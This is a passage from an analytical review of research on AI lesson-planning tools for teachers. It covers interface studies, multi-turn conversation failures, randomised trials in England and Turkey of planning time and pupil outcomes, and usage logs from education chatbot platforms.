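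In *LessonPlanner*, Fan, Wang and Chen (2024) built a tool that lets teachers revise a lesson plan part by part. The teacher enters the course, topic and level, and GPT-4 suggests goals, which she can edit and regenerate until she is satisfied. The tool then drafts an outline in separate blocks, each labelled with steps from Gagné's nine events of instruction, a list that runs from gaining attention to helping learners retain what they have learned. She can expand one block, request a multiple-choice question about a selected passage, or change the events in a section, and the rest of the plan stays as it was.

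Twelve students at a Chinese university each planned two 90-minute computing lessons, one with LessonPlanner and one with ChatGPT on GPT-4. A teacher of the subject received the plans in shuffled order and gave the LessonPlanner ones an average of 32.25 out of 42, against 26.33 for the ChatGPT ones. The largest gain was in detail. The students also found planning less mentally demanding with LessonPlanner, rating it 2.75 on a seven-point scale, against 4.58 with ChatGPT. The LessonPlanner plans matched content to objectives only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant, so settling the goal first may improve alignment less than one would hope.

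The ChatGPT group could send as many messages as they liked, so the experiment compared organised revision with free conversation. It didn't test either against a single reply. Some of the gain may also have come from Gagné's list, which works like the hidden instruction in any template. Liu's review overstates the evidence for the tool by describing 12 teachers as evaluators. The 12 were students who wrote the plans, and one teacher scored the plans.

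Fan and colleagues also interviewed practising teachers, who disagreed about whether the extra interaction was worth it. Two said that choosing among suggestions took effort but gave them ideas they wouldn't have had. A primary mathematics teacher found it draining to check every output. The tool had introduced the area of a parallelogram through the formula for a triangle, which his pupils would not meet until the next chapter. In earlier interviews, one novice lecturer had said that going back and forth to refine a model's unsatisfactory first answer was not appealing.

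The software can also ask the questions. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) gave 41 university instructors two versions of TeaPT, a chatbot that advises on teaching problems such as student engagement and assessment. The Socratic version replied with short questions and the narrative version with long suggestions. Instructors engaged more with the Socratic version but preferred the narrative one for guidance they could act on. Less experienced instructors who were optimistic about AI tended to favour the questions, while experienced and cautious ones favoured the suggestions. The Socratic version ran on an adapted Llama 2 and the narrative version on ChatGPT, so model quality may explain some of the preference. TeaPT doesn't write lesson plans, but questions could bring out a constraint such as the Thursday lab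 before there is a draft to fixate on.

Teachers who helped design an AI planning tool wanted to choose between project ideas early. Ravi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Co-designing Large Language Model Tools for Project-Based Learning with K-12 Educators*, worked with 11 teachers experienced in project-based learning, in which pupils spend an extended period on a realistic task. One teacher estimated that defining a project and its assessments takes more than 40 hours. In the resulting design, the teacher enters goals, standards, group size and duration, and the tool returns several project ideas. The teacher then refines one of them before lesson planning begins. The teachers who reviewed the design, including 30 from outside the original group, asked for adjustable durations and a way to work on ideas live with colleagues. Ravi and colleagues sketched the screens but did not build the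 tool, so the study is evidence of what teachers want and can't show whether the tool would give them better projects.

### When long conversations make the output worse

All of these designs assume that a model can keep track of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. The researchers cut each instruction into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks only how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

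Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 90 per cent when the models had the whole instruction at the start and 65 per cent when it arrived in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. The models tended to answer too early, guess at details they hadn't yet received, and then rely on their own wrong answers. The invented conversation above has the same kind of fault, since the old exit ticket stayed in the plan after the goal changed.

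The models mainly became less consistent. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes a remedy, reports that their best-case performance fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between their best and worst attempts grew by 112 per cent. Two long conversations about a lesson could therefore produce good results in one case and poor results in the other, even with much the same messages. This would add to the variation that Dornburg and Davin found in single replies.

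There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to teachers. Laban and colleagues' simulated user had all the information from the start and released it slowly, so it could always have sent everything at once. A teacher often finds out what she needs to say only by reading the draft. The simulated user also just moved on to the next piece of information, whereas a teacher can tell the model that its exit ticket is wrong. Laban and colleagues believe real conversations would go worse than their simulations, because real users wander and may never supply everything the model needs. The simulations could therefore overstate the problem for some teachers and understate it for others, and none of this work used lesson plans.

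Later tests suggest that the problem is real but can be removed. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports losses of at least 31 per cent before any remedy, and describes a training method that recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the gap, although the smallest model became somewhat worse at single requests. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) repeated the test with retrieval, which curriculum-grounded tools rely on, and the problem remained. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was split into conversational clues, and others retrieved the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model, however, kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

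The failures also occur outside simulations. Reviewers for *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) examined real users' conversations and traced the failures that depended on several turns to six recurring causes. The sample came from conversations already flagged as likely to contain problems, so it can't show how common such failures are.

For some retrieval methods, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* found that consolidating the conversation closed the gap completely. A teacher can do this by hand. After the fourth turn, she could list her requirements (the goal about a tree's mass, the belief about soil, last week's results, no lab and 45 minutes) and send them as the first message of a new chat. She could reuse most of the list for the next lesson. The conversation helps her work out the requirements, and a single detailed prompt gives the model the best chance of meeting them. Dornburg and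 Davin found that such a prompt could produce a perfect score.

### Editable documents, class records and agents

As of 2026, many assistants can keep a draft as a document, rather than only in a chat, so the user can edit it directly or change one passage at a time. This saves retyping, but it also makes it easy to change the goal at the top without updating the exit ticket at the bottom.

Asking the model to make the edits can introduce errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, among the strongest models at the time, had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average after 20 interactions. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not flag them. The risk may be lower for a lesson plan, since a clumsy sentence matters less there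 than in code or music notation, four turns is far fewer than 20, and companies have since released stronger models. But mistakes in an answer key matter more, and a teacher who adapts the same unit all term could easily reach 20 edits, so it would be sensible to keep the earlier versions.

Stored information about the class, such as what Gemini can read from Google Classroom, reduces the need for revision because the first draft could start from the belief about soil. The teacher would still have to add any information that nobody had entered.

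Agents, which carry out a series of steps without a new prompt for each, could do more. An agent could compare the exit ticket with the objective, add up the minutes and check a calendar before the teacher saw the plan. These checks would probably have caught the faults that came to light in the second and third turns of the photosynthesis lesson. They would have helped less with the first and fourth turns, where the teacher decided what the lesson was for and saw what her class would need next. If an agent settled those points for her, she might get a better plan for Tuesday but miss a chance to think about the week. None of the experiments in this section tested such an agent with teachers, so this is a prediction based on the kinds of fault they found.

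The way busy teachers work is likely to be the more lasting limit. The students who used LessonPlanner had 40 minutes for each lesson and the chance of a cash prize for the best plan. Two researchers watched the teachers in Walkington and colleagues' study. A teacher with five lessons to prepare for the next day may stop once the tool has produced a lesson, as teachers in the Turkish trial tended to do. Better software can make each round of revision quicker and ask about the lab before it starts to write, but the teacher still has to read the draft closely enough to object to it.

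## Randomised trials: planning time, quality of materials and pupils' results

To find out how AI tools affect teachers' everyday work, researchers have run randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the tool. In a large enough trial, the two groups start out much alike, so the tool is the most likely cause of any later difference. In two English trials, researchers measured how long teachers spent on preparation and how good their materials were. In a Turkish trial, they measured what pupils thought of their courses and how they did in exams.

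### ChatGPT in English science departments

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials of teaching methods, and the Hg Foundation commissioned NFER to test ChatGPT in the summer term of 2024. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, report on 259 teachers of Year 7 and Year 8 science (ages 11 to 13) in 68 schools. NFER randomised schools rather than individual teachers, which was sensible because science departments share worksheets, and ChatGPT's output could have reached colleagues who were meant to work without it.

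Half the schools, with 129 teachers, joined the ChatGPT group, according to Whittaker in *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%*. NFER asked these teachers to use ChatGPT as much as possible but let them decide when. They also had an online guide from the consultancy Bain & Company. NFER asked teachers in the other 34 schools not to use any generative AI to prepare these lessons. Teachers in both groups recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary for ten weeks and were told not to prepare more than they normally would.

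Very few of the teachers had used AI for planning before, so the trial came close to comparing ChatGPT with no AI. Teachers had five weeks to get used to the tool, and NFER's main result covers weeks six to ten. In weeks six to ten, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing Year 7 and 8 science, compared with 81.5 minutes for teachers without AI, a difference of 25.3 minutes or 31 per cent.

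The time saved is large for the amount of use. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, report that teachers taught these classes for about five hours a week on average and typically used ChatGPT for only about a third of the lessons. If each lesson lasted an hour, they used it for roughly 1.7 lessons a week and saved 15 minutes on each. Most wanted help with a single activity, often a quiz or a set of questions. Writing a quiz and its answers by hand can easily take 15 minutes, so the result is believable.

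The teachers had ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, which could not make images and gave its answers in a restrictive format. According to NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries*, some teachers used it less partly because of these limits and partly because they already had resources for many lessons. Companies have since removed most of the limits on images and format, but departments that already have a full set of slides still have little reason to generate new ones.

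Teachers rarely sent a follow-up message to improve ChatGPT's output. Poet and Aston write that those who adapted materials successfully usually specified a reading age, because ChatGPT's normal style was too dense for many pupils in these years.

To check quality, NFER collected examples of resources made by both groups. A panel of science teachers who did not know the project's purpose ranked them, and NFER found no evidence of a difference in quality. But teachers sent in fewer resources than NFER had hoped for and chose which ones to send. If both groups sent their best work, the panel would have missed any difference in their ordinary work. A small sample can also miss a real difference, so the result is only moderately reassuring.

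The time figures come from teachers' diaries, and every teacher knew which group they were in. Those trying out a tool that is supposed to save time may have unintentionally rounded down. ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, dates from late July 2024, a few days before the trial ended. Researchers normally register a trial before it starts, to avoid suspicion that they chose the outcome after seeing the data. The late entry matters little here because the main outcome in the registry is the one NFER reported. The entry lists no measure of what pupils learned.

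### Aila in English primary schools

NFER then tested Aila, Oak's assistant, which drafts a lesson part by part from Oak's library, and published the results in October 2026. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, 464 teachers in 108 schools took part. The foundation's project page lists 86 schools, which was probably the recruitment target. The teachers taught Years 3 to 6 (ages 7 to 11) and could use Aila in any subject for ten weeks in the autumn term of 2025.

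NFER accepted only teachers who expected to make at least some resources from scratch that term, and excluded anyone who already used Aila regularly. The result therefore applies to teachers who had some planning time to save. A school that buys a complete scheme for every subject would probably gain less. NFER also offered schools up to £130 for each teacher who completed all the diaries and shared lesson plans.

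Teachers in this trial's comparison group could use ChatGPT or anything else except Aila, and NFER asked both groups not to take new resources from Oak's main website. The saving is therefore the gain from having Aila when other AI tools are already available. That was the realistic choice for English schools by 2025, since in a 2024 survey that Poet and Aston cite, 57 per cent of teachers reported using some AI tool for school work.

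In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers in the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on lessons and resources, against 3.3 hours in the comparison group, a saving of 49 minutes, or about 24 per cent. Independent teachers judged samples of the resources and found those from the Aila group no worse. The foundation gave the time results of both English trials a "high" security rating, which measures how much confidence a trial's design and delivery justify.

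Teachers used Aila very little, however. In the Aila group, 81 per cent tried it at least once, but in an average week they used it for only about 7 per cent of lessons, and use fell over the ten weeks. Aila's main function is to plan a whole lesson from scratch, which these teachers seldom needed to do. They also had to adapt what they downloaded, and many preferred other AI tools. Fewer than one in five thought that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

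The science teachers in the earlier trial had used ChatGPT 3.5, a weaker model, for about a third of their lessons. The UK government's record of the tool, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, lists GPT-4o as the model that users talk to, although Oak may have changed it by the time of the trial. Aila therefore got less use than plain ChatGPT 3.5, despite having a better model and drawing on vetted lessons. The comparison is rough because primary and secondary teachers plan differently, but it suggests that teachers' use of a tool depends heavily on whether it does the jobs that come up in an ordinary week, which more often involve writing a quiz than planning a complete lesson.

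### How much each Aila lesson would have to save

Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, state that the whole time saving came from 7 per cent of lessons. John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, told them that planning from scratch takes a long time, particularly for teachers early in their careers.

NFER's figures are for a whole week, so the calculation depends on how many lessons a primary teacher gives. Twenty to 25 is a reasonable assumption for someone who teaches nearly full time.

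| Lessons a week (assumed) | Lessons planned with Aila, at 7% | Saving needed per Aila lesson | Average preparation per lesson in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 25 | 1.75 | 28 minutes | 8 minutes |

To account for the 24.6 per cent saving, each lesson planned with Aila would have to save about 3.5 times as much time as the comparison group spent planning an average lesson. This ratio is the saving divided by 7 per cent, so it does not depend on the assumed number of lessons. The same calculation for the ChatGPT trial gives about 0.9.

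A saving of that size is possible if the lessons in question were unusually slow to plan. Suppose a teacher has 25 lessons a week and plans 1.75 of them from scratch, at an hour each. Those lessons would take 105 of the comparison group's 199 minutes, leaving about four minutes for each of the others, which is enough to open last year's slides and check them. With Aila, each lesson from scratch would take about 32 minutes, including the time to adapt the draft.

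Aila could plausibly halve the time for a lesson like that, but other factors may well have contributed to the 49 minutes. Teachers in the Aila group who tried it and disliked it may have used other AI tools more often than they otherwise would have. Teachers could also have taken a quiz or worksheet from a lesson drafted with Aila and used it in the next lesson, without counting that as a second use.

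The rule that neither group should collect new lessons from Oak's website may also account for some of the measured saving. Aila draws on the same library, so its users could still reach Oak's material indirectly, while teachers in the comparison group who usually relied on Oak lost a source. Teachers may also have been optimistic in their diaries, as they may have been in the ChatGPT trial.

Teachers who used Aila more saved more time, even when NFER left out the first week and the half-term break. This supports the view that Aila itself saved the time. But the trial randomised only access, and teachers chose how much to use it. Those who used it most may have had the most unfamiliar topics to teach. A diary of the minutes spent and the tool used for each lesson would show how the 49 minutes arose.

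### A Turkish trial that measured pupils

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth's *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (2026) examined the effects on pupils in a trial run in spring 2025 in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, the analysis covered 14 schools, 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, with more than 14,000 records, each for one pupil in one course. Edutopia's figure of more than 500 teachers appears to refer to the same trial, but only 193 were in the analysis.

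The trial randomly gave some teachers an assistant built on GPT-4o, while the rest worked as usual. Some teachers with the assistant also received weekly reminders with statistics on their own use. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the trial lasted ten weeks and that the tool was customised to Turkey's national curriculum. Weak alignment is therefore less likely to explain the results than it would be for a plain chatbot. As in the Aila trial, teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools.

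Pupils whose teachers had the assistant rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. These ratings measure intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn something for its own sake, which fell by 0.11 standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. A fall of 0.11 SD would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 46th from the bottom. One pupil would hardly notice this change, but it would be a concern across a whole school system.

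Average exam marks did not change. The exams were standardised and came from outside the schools, so teachers could not have hidden a fall by marking more generously. Pupils' confidence fell on average, though Kirschner notes that the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

The results were worse for pupils of lower-performing teachers. Their achievement fell by 0.129 SD and their confidence by 0.183 SD, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 45th and 43rd respectively. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and perhaps a small gain. Kirschner concludes that AI widened the gap between teachers. He has long criticised claims that technology will transform schools, but he says he is also usually critical of Duckworth's work, so he had no special reason to praise this trial.

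The way the researchers identified lower-performing teachers makes the gap harder to interpret. Barshay explains that they used the marks that each teacher's pupils had before the trial. Low marks may mean weak teaching, but they may also mean that a teacher had the pupils who found school hardest. In the second case, the result could be partly about pupils who needed more careful explanations than the AI-made materials gave them. A school leader would respond to weak teaching with training for the teacher, and to a struggling class with extra support for the pupils.

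The exams also had a ceiling. De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, notes that marks were already very high in both groups. Some pupils could therefore lose some understanding and still get nearly everything right, and those at the top could not show a gain. Pupils of lower-performing teachers had more room to move in both directions. This weakens the evidence that AI did not harm the other pupils and that it widened the gap. Motivation, which the exam ceiling did not affect, fell across the whole sample.

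The trial randomly assigned teachers, who could share materials with colleagues in the other group. Sharing would make the groups more alike and the measured harm smaller. The private chain's pupils may also differ from those in state schools, and ten weeks is too short to show whether teachers would get better at using the tool.

### The "crutch" explanation

Sungu told Barshay that teachers might be using AI "as a crutch", handing over the task and so lowering the quality of their teaching. In this explanation, stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft and rework it, while weaker ones use it unchanged. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials teachers made.

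In the usage records, about two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabuses. Far fewer were about misconceptions or adapting work for different pupils. The median conversation had two prompts from the teacher. This fits the idea that teachers use the assistant as a crutch, but can't confirm it, since a teacher can download a worksheet after two prompts and rewrite half of it in a word processor.

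De Bruyckere describes two mechanisms that the researchers propose. One is that AI materials displace the examples, jokes and ways of explaining that pupils associate with their teacher. This could make lessons duller even when the teacher is excellent and the worksheet accurate, which would fit the fall in motivation across the whole sample. The other is that teachers think less about the lesson because the tool has done some of the work. This should do the most harm where the teacher doesn't fix the draft, which would fit the lower marks in one group of classes.

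Other explanations are possible. Pupils may rate a course lower once they suspect that AI wrote the worksheets, whatever their quality. Teachers may have lost time learning a new tool in the middle of the year. The materials may also have been worse than what teachers would have made or downloaded, in which case a newer model could remove some of the harm. A better model would help less with materials that lack the teacher's voice, unless teachers gave it enough of their own material, and it would not help when a teacher hasn't thought through the lesson.

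Researchers could test these explanations against each other by collecting the final materials, watching some lessons and asking pupils which worksheets they thought AI had written. They could also give one group of teachers finished AI materials and require another to write an outline before using the same model. If the crutch explanation is right, pupils whose teachers wrote outlines should do better.

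Teachers who had already used AI heavily before the trial saw larger falls in motivation, even though an extra assistant should have changed least for them. Perhaps they also used the assistant for more of their teaching. By the end, they had become more pessimistic about whether AI helps pupils, while those who had used it less had become more optimistic, and teachers' average view had not changed.

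This last finding suggests that teachers may not always notice when an AI lesson goes wrong. They can see within days whether a lesson worked, but a fall of 0.11 SD in how much pupils enjoy a course would be hard to notice in class. Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but has different incentives. The teacher chooses the tool and saves time, but any harm falls on the pupil.

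### How the results fit together

The English results look encouraging and the Turkish ones do not, but they don't contradict each other.

| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial | Turkish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | English state secondary schools, science, ages 11 to 13 | English state primary schools, any subject, ages 7 to 11 | Private middle and high schools in Turkey |
| Date | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2025 |
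| Teachers | 259 | 464 | 193 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI except Aila | Usual practice, which could include other AI |
| What researchers measured | Preparation time, quality of resources | Preparation time, quality of resources | Pupils' motivation, confidence and exam marks |
| Main result | 31% less time, no difference in quality found | 24% less time, quality no worse | Motivation down 0.11 SD, average marks unchanged |

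The main reason is that the researchers measured different things. NFER did not test the pupils in either English trial, so their motivation could have fallen, as it did in Turkey, without this appearing in the results. Pupils may instead have benefited from having teachers who were less tired or had more time to mark their work.

A panel that ranks worksheets also can't see how a teacher explains them or whether she knows why a particular question is there. Each resource may be good on its own while the term becomes monotonous. Sungu thinks AI-generated materials can be technically good enough and still make teaching more boring because they are so similar. If he is right, an English panel could have given the Turkish worksheets decent marks.

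The results also depend on what the comparison groups were using. In the ChatGPT trial, the 31 per cent saving is close to the full effect of using AI for the first time. Aila's 24 per cent saving is relative to colleagues who were free to use ChatGPT, so it could understate the total time AI saved Aila's users. In the Turkish trial, some teachers in the comparison group were already using AI, so the fall in motivation is the effect of supplying this particular assistant. If other AI tools have similar effects on pupils, a comparison with no AI would have found a larger fall. Barshay's report describes the trial as a comparison between a customised assistant and whatever teachers chose to do on their own.

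Teachers may have used the tools differently too. English science teachers mostly asked ChatGPT for one activity within a lesson whose slides and sequence their department had already settled. The Turkish teachers asked for whole sets of lecture notes, exams and syllabuses. In Brown and Edelson's terms, the science teachers could offload a quiz and still adapt the lesson around it, which leaves teachers more of the design than offloading the notes does. The researchers did not compare the two patterns directly, so this remains a hypothesis, but a school could easily act on it by using AI for parts of lessons before whole ones.

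### Who gained time and whose pupils lost

In both English trials, teachers with less confidence in their subject knowledge saved more time. In the Aila trial, newer teachers also saved more. Teachers who were confident with technology also gained more. These patterns fit the prediction that experienced teachers would save less.

The teachers who saved the most time in England thus resemble, at least partly, those whose pupils lost most in Turkey, but the groups are not the same. A physicist teaching biology for the first time is unsure of the subject but may be an excellent teacher, and a new teacher may have a class with high marks. The overlap is still large enough to be a concern, because AI may save the most time where the teacher is least able to judge the result.

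Less confident teachers saved more time than their more confident colleagues, even though Poet and Aston warn that they may have a bigger task in checking AI output for accuracy, because they have to look up facts that a specialist knows. They may have planned so slowly without AI that they saved time even after careful checking, or they may have checked less than they needed to. The diaries recorded only hours, so they don't show which explanation is right.

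The answer affects how to interpret the time saving. A teacher who has never taught photosynthesis normally spends part of her planning time learning it, and that is when she might discover that pupils expect the plant's food to come from soil. If she reads about this misconception in Aila's material while planning, she learns the same thing faster. If she downloads the slides and first reads about it in class, the 49 minutes saved include preparation she skipped. In its summary, the Education Endowment Foundation similarly warns that time saved does not necessarily mean better planning, and that schools should consider how far a tool encourages teachers to hand over the whole task.

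Shulman's account implied that an AI tool would improve novices' written plans most. The Turkish trial gives no reason to doubt that, but it suggests that a better plan may not benefit pupils if their teacher didn't work it out. NFER could check this in England by repeating the Aila trial, testing the pupils at the end and reporting their results separately by their teachers' experience. If pupils of new teachers did no worse, schools could offer Aila to those teachers with much more confidence.

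### Evidence from universities and a trial due in 2027

A larger experiment in higher education had more positive results, though it did not study lesson planning directly. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they believed would best help their own students. Students' results in supervised, in-person exams improved, but their engagement and satisfaction with the courses did not change.

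AI may help when teachers design the tool themselves and harm when someone else designs it. The Turkish teachers received one assistant that the researchers had chosen, whereas the university instructors made their own and could refine them. That would fit Braverman's worry about separating conception from execution, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. University students are older and work more independently, the instructors' tools were for teaching and not necessarily for preparing lessons, and the comparison was with other courses, not with a standard assistant. A trial that gave half the teachers a finished tool and helped the other half build one would test the idea properly.

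The Education Endowment Foundation's next trial, described in *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, will test guidance on using Copilot. From February 2027, the Behavioural Insights Team will give some subject departments in English colleges short, practical guidance on the tool. Other departments will carry on as usual, using any AI tools they like, and get the guidance after the trial ends in June. Teachers will keep weekly diaries until late May, and about half will share materials for a quality check.

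The plan includes lesson observations and focus groups with learners, which the two English school trials lacked. These might show whether AI-planned lessons feel different to the people in them. One weakness is that the Behavioural Insights Team will evaluate guidance it wrote itself. Another is that departments in the same college could share the guidance, although colleges get £100 only if they prevent this. The planned measures also cover time, materials and feedback, but not exam results. The foundation has separately set up a £2.5 million fund for research on how generative AI affects learning, including what happens when people leave the thinking to the tool.

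## Records of how teachers use AI tools

The diaries in the English trials recorded how long teachers spent on preparation, but not what they typed or whether they replied to the AI's first draft. The companies that run AI tools store that information automatically. Several have given university researchers usage logs with names removed, covering thousands of teachers doing their ordinary work. These logs can show how common single-turn prompting is.

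### How long the conversations are

SchoolAI gave researchers at Stanford University the messages that teachers sent to its chatbots in October 2024. *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, by Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, examines more than 150,000 prompts from 4,422 teachers, excluding anyone who used the product on only one day. The teachers started 15,643 threads (separate chat tabs), and the median thread contained fewer than ten prompts from the teacher. For Coteacher, SchoolAI's general assistant, Leiva and colleagues report a range of two to seven prompts, which probably covers the middle half of threads. If so, at most about a quarter of Coteacher threads stopped after a single prompt.

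A teacher can leave a tab open for weeks and use the same thread for a quiz, an email and a reading passage, so a thread of six prompts may not be one lesson revised five times. The data had no times for individual messages, so Leiva and colleagues could not reliably tell where one task ended and the next began. SchoolAI's Essay Grading Assistant had a median of ten prompts per thread, probably because teachers sent at least one message for each pupil's essay.

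Researchers at the University of Washington have studied another platform, Colleague AI, which runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. In *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 140,000 of its messages. (This is not the Liu who tested physics plans.) The last and largest stage covered 104,266 messages from 13,071 conversations in May 2025. That is an average of about eight messages per conversation, including the model's replies, so teachers sent about four. Two of the seven authors work for the company behind the platform.

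A later study, *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,891 teachers in 12 Washington State school districts from September to December 2025. Teachers averaged 12 conversations and 143 messages each, or about 12 messages per conversation. The paper doesn't make clear whether the message total includes the model's replies.

| Record | Period | Length of a conversation |
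|---|---|---|
| SchoolAI, all chatbots | October 2024 | Median below 10 prompts from the teacher |
| SchoolAI, general assistant | October 2024 | 2 to 7 prompts from the teacher |
| Assistant in the Turkish trial | Spring 2025 | Median of 2 prompts from the teacher |
| Colleague AI, all users | May 2025 | Mean of 8 messages, about 4 of them from the teacher |
| Colleague AI, 12 districts | September to December 2025 | Mean of about 12 messages, perhaps 6 of them from the teacher |

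The two means are probably higher than is typical for a teacher, because a few very long conversations raise an average. Even so, most conversations on these platforms seem to be short but longer than one turn, which weakens the claim that teachers take a chatbot's first reply. It is weaker evidence of whether they revise their lessons. Liu and colleagues mention a high proportion of messages that refine earlier output, but they don't count them. They also found follow-ups such as "continue", "yes" and "add more", which their software struggled to classify and which a teacher can send without deciding anything about the lesson.

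If the teacher in the invented photosynthesis conversation had stopped after two prompts, the median in Turkey, the plan would have had a new goal but the old exit ticket. Four prompts, the Colleague AI average, would have been just enough to bring in last week's results. The number of prompts limits how much a teacher can revise, and many conversations are short.

In the Washington districts, teachers who had used the platform in 21 or more sessions were more likely than lighter users to refer back to the model's earlier replies and ask for changes. Teachers may learn to revise as they get used to a tool, or those who already work this way may get better results and so keep using it. Four months of records can't distinguish these explanations.

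Judging by the logs, a fairer test of the tools would score lesson plans after two prompts and again after four, which is closer to ordinary use. Trust and colleagues scored a chatbot's first reply to a brief request, which is less than many teachers end up with. An experiment that gave a teacher an hour with a model would produce better output than most teachers get.

### What teachers ask for

Leiva and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the SchoolAI prompts by purpose. Just over half were "doing" prompts, which ask the chatbot to produce something, such as a lesson plan or a quiz. Another 31 per cent were "asking" prompts, which seek information or advice. The remaining 15 per cent were "expressing" prompts, in which teachers share a thought without requesting anything. Some of these may be material for a task. One, which praises a girl's behaviour and calls her an example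 to her classmates, reads like notes for a report or reference.

When Leiva and colleagues sorted teachers' requests by both purpose and topic, the largest group was requests for information about curriculum and content. One teacher asked what cotton brokers were and how they made money. She was filling a gap in her own knowledge, as teachers have long done with textbooks, and Shulman would have counted this as part of preparing to teach. The logs therefore don't support the idea that teachers only ask for finished lessons, although they can't show how much of the answers teachers remembered.

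Teachers wrote about planning in 63.8 per cent of conversations on Colleague AI, and about learning standards in 34.2 per cent. They asked for help with a classroom activity (44.7 per cent of conversations) more often than with an entire lesson (13.5 per cent) or a unit (8 per cent). Science teachers in England who used ChatGPT in NFER's trial also mostly wanted a single activity.

When Liu and colleagues also counted the model's replies, the share of conversations that dealt with standards rose to 61.9 per cent. So in more than a quarter of all conversations, the model brought up standards when the teacher had not. This may help a teacher who forgot to check, though a reply that mentions a standard may not meet it.

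Teachers described their pupils' needs or their classroom in 43.3 per cent of conversations. In the others, they apparently told the model nothing about who the lesson was for, which probably helps explain why plans come out generic in everyday use.

These percentages are rough. The labels were applied by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the same family as the one that ran the platform. On teachers' messages, its agreement with human coders was 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.59 between two human coders. Agreement rose to 0.83 when people checked Haiku's labels instead of writing their own, but Liu and colleagues warn that the checkers may have accepted those labels too readily. Differences of a few points between categories mean little, though the gap between 44.7 per cent for activities and 13.5 per cent for whole lessons is probably real.

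### General assistants and specialised tools

SchoolAI offered teachers ten chatbots in October 2024. Nine were specialised, for tasks such as grading essays or coaching on curriculum, and the tenth, Coteacher, was general-purpose. Among teachers who started more than one thread, 84 per cent used only one chatbot. About three-quarters of the teachers used Coteacher at least once, and no more than 12 per cent used any one specialised assistant. Most teachers who tried a specialised assistant started only one thread with it that month.

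Martinez Claeys and colleagues studied MagicSchool's records of about 87,000 American teachers who were in the top 5 per cent of users between May 2023 and November 2025. The general assistant, Raina, was the most used tool, with about 18 per cent of threads, and its share was nearly the same in elementary, middle and high schools. But at every grade level, teachers used some categories of task-specific tools more than chatbots.

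The second most popular tool was the Text Rewriter, which shortens a passage or changes its reading level. Elementary teachers used it even more than they used Raina. Middle and high school teachers relied more on tools for feedback, quizzes and teaching materials, while elementary teachers relied more on tools for emails and administration. The lesson plan generator was in the top ten, but the teachers used MagicSchool for all kinds of paperwork.

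Differences between the products may explain much of the contrast. SchoolAI's specialised assistants were chat windows like Coteacher, so teachers gained little by switching to them. MagicSchool's tools are mostly forms, which save teachers from working out what to type. Raina's share of threads may also understate how much work teachers do with it, because each use of a form may start a new thread, whereas one long chat with Raina could cover a quiz, a worksheet and an email.

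Experience with AI tools doesn't seem to change teachers' habits in one consistent way. MagicSchool's heaviest users spread their work over many tools, but Colleague AI's heaviest users concentrated on its general assistant, Claire, while lighter users and latecomers tried more features. Stanford SCALE's *Stanford Study Reveals AI’s Growing Place In K–12 Classrooms* describes an earlier study that recorded every action more than 9,000 teachers took on SchoolAI. According to GovTech's *Stanford Study*, teachers who used SchoolAI more shifted from chatbots for pupils towards features for their own work, such as planning and grading.

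A teacher could be among MagicSchool's top 5 per cent of users without using it often. The cut-off was 52 separate days over about two and a half years, which is fewer than two days a month for someone who joined at the start. Martinez Claeys and colleagues don't report how many messages a thread contained, so there is no public figure on how often teachers go back and change the results of the form-based tools, where single-turn use seems most likely.

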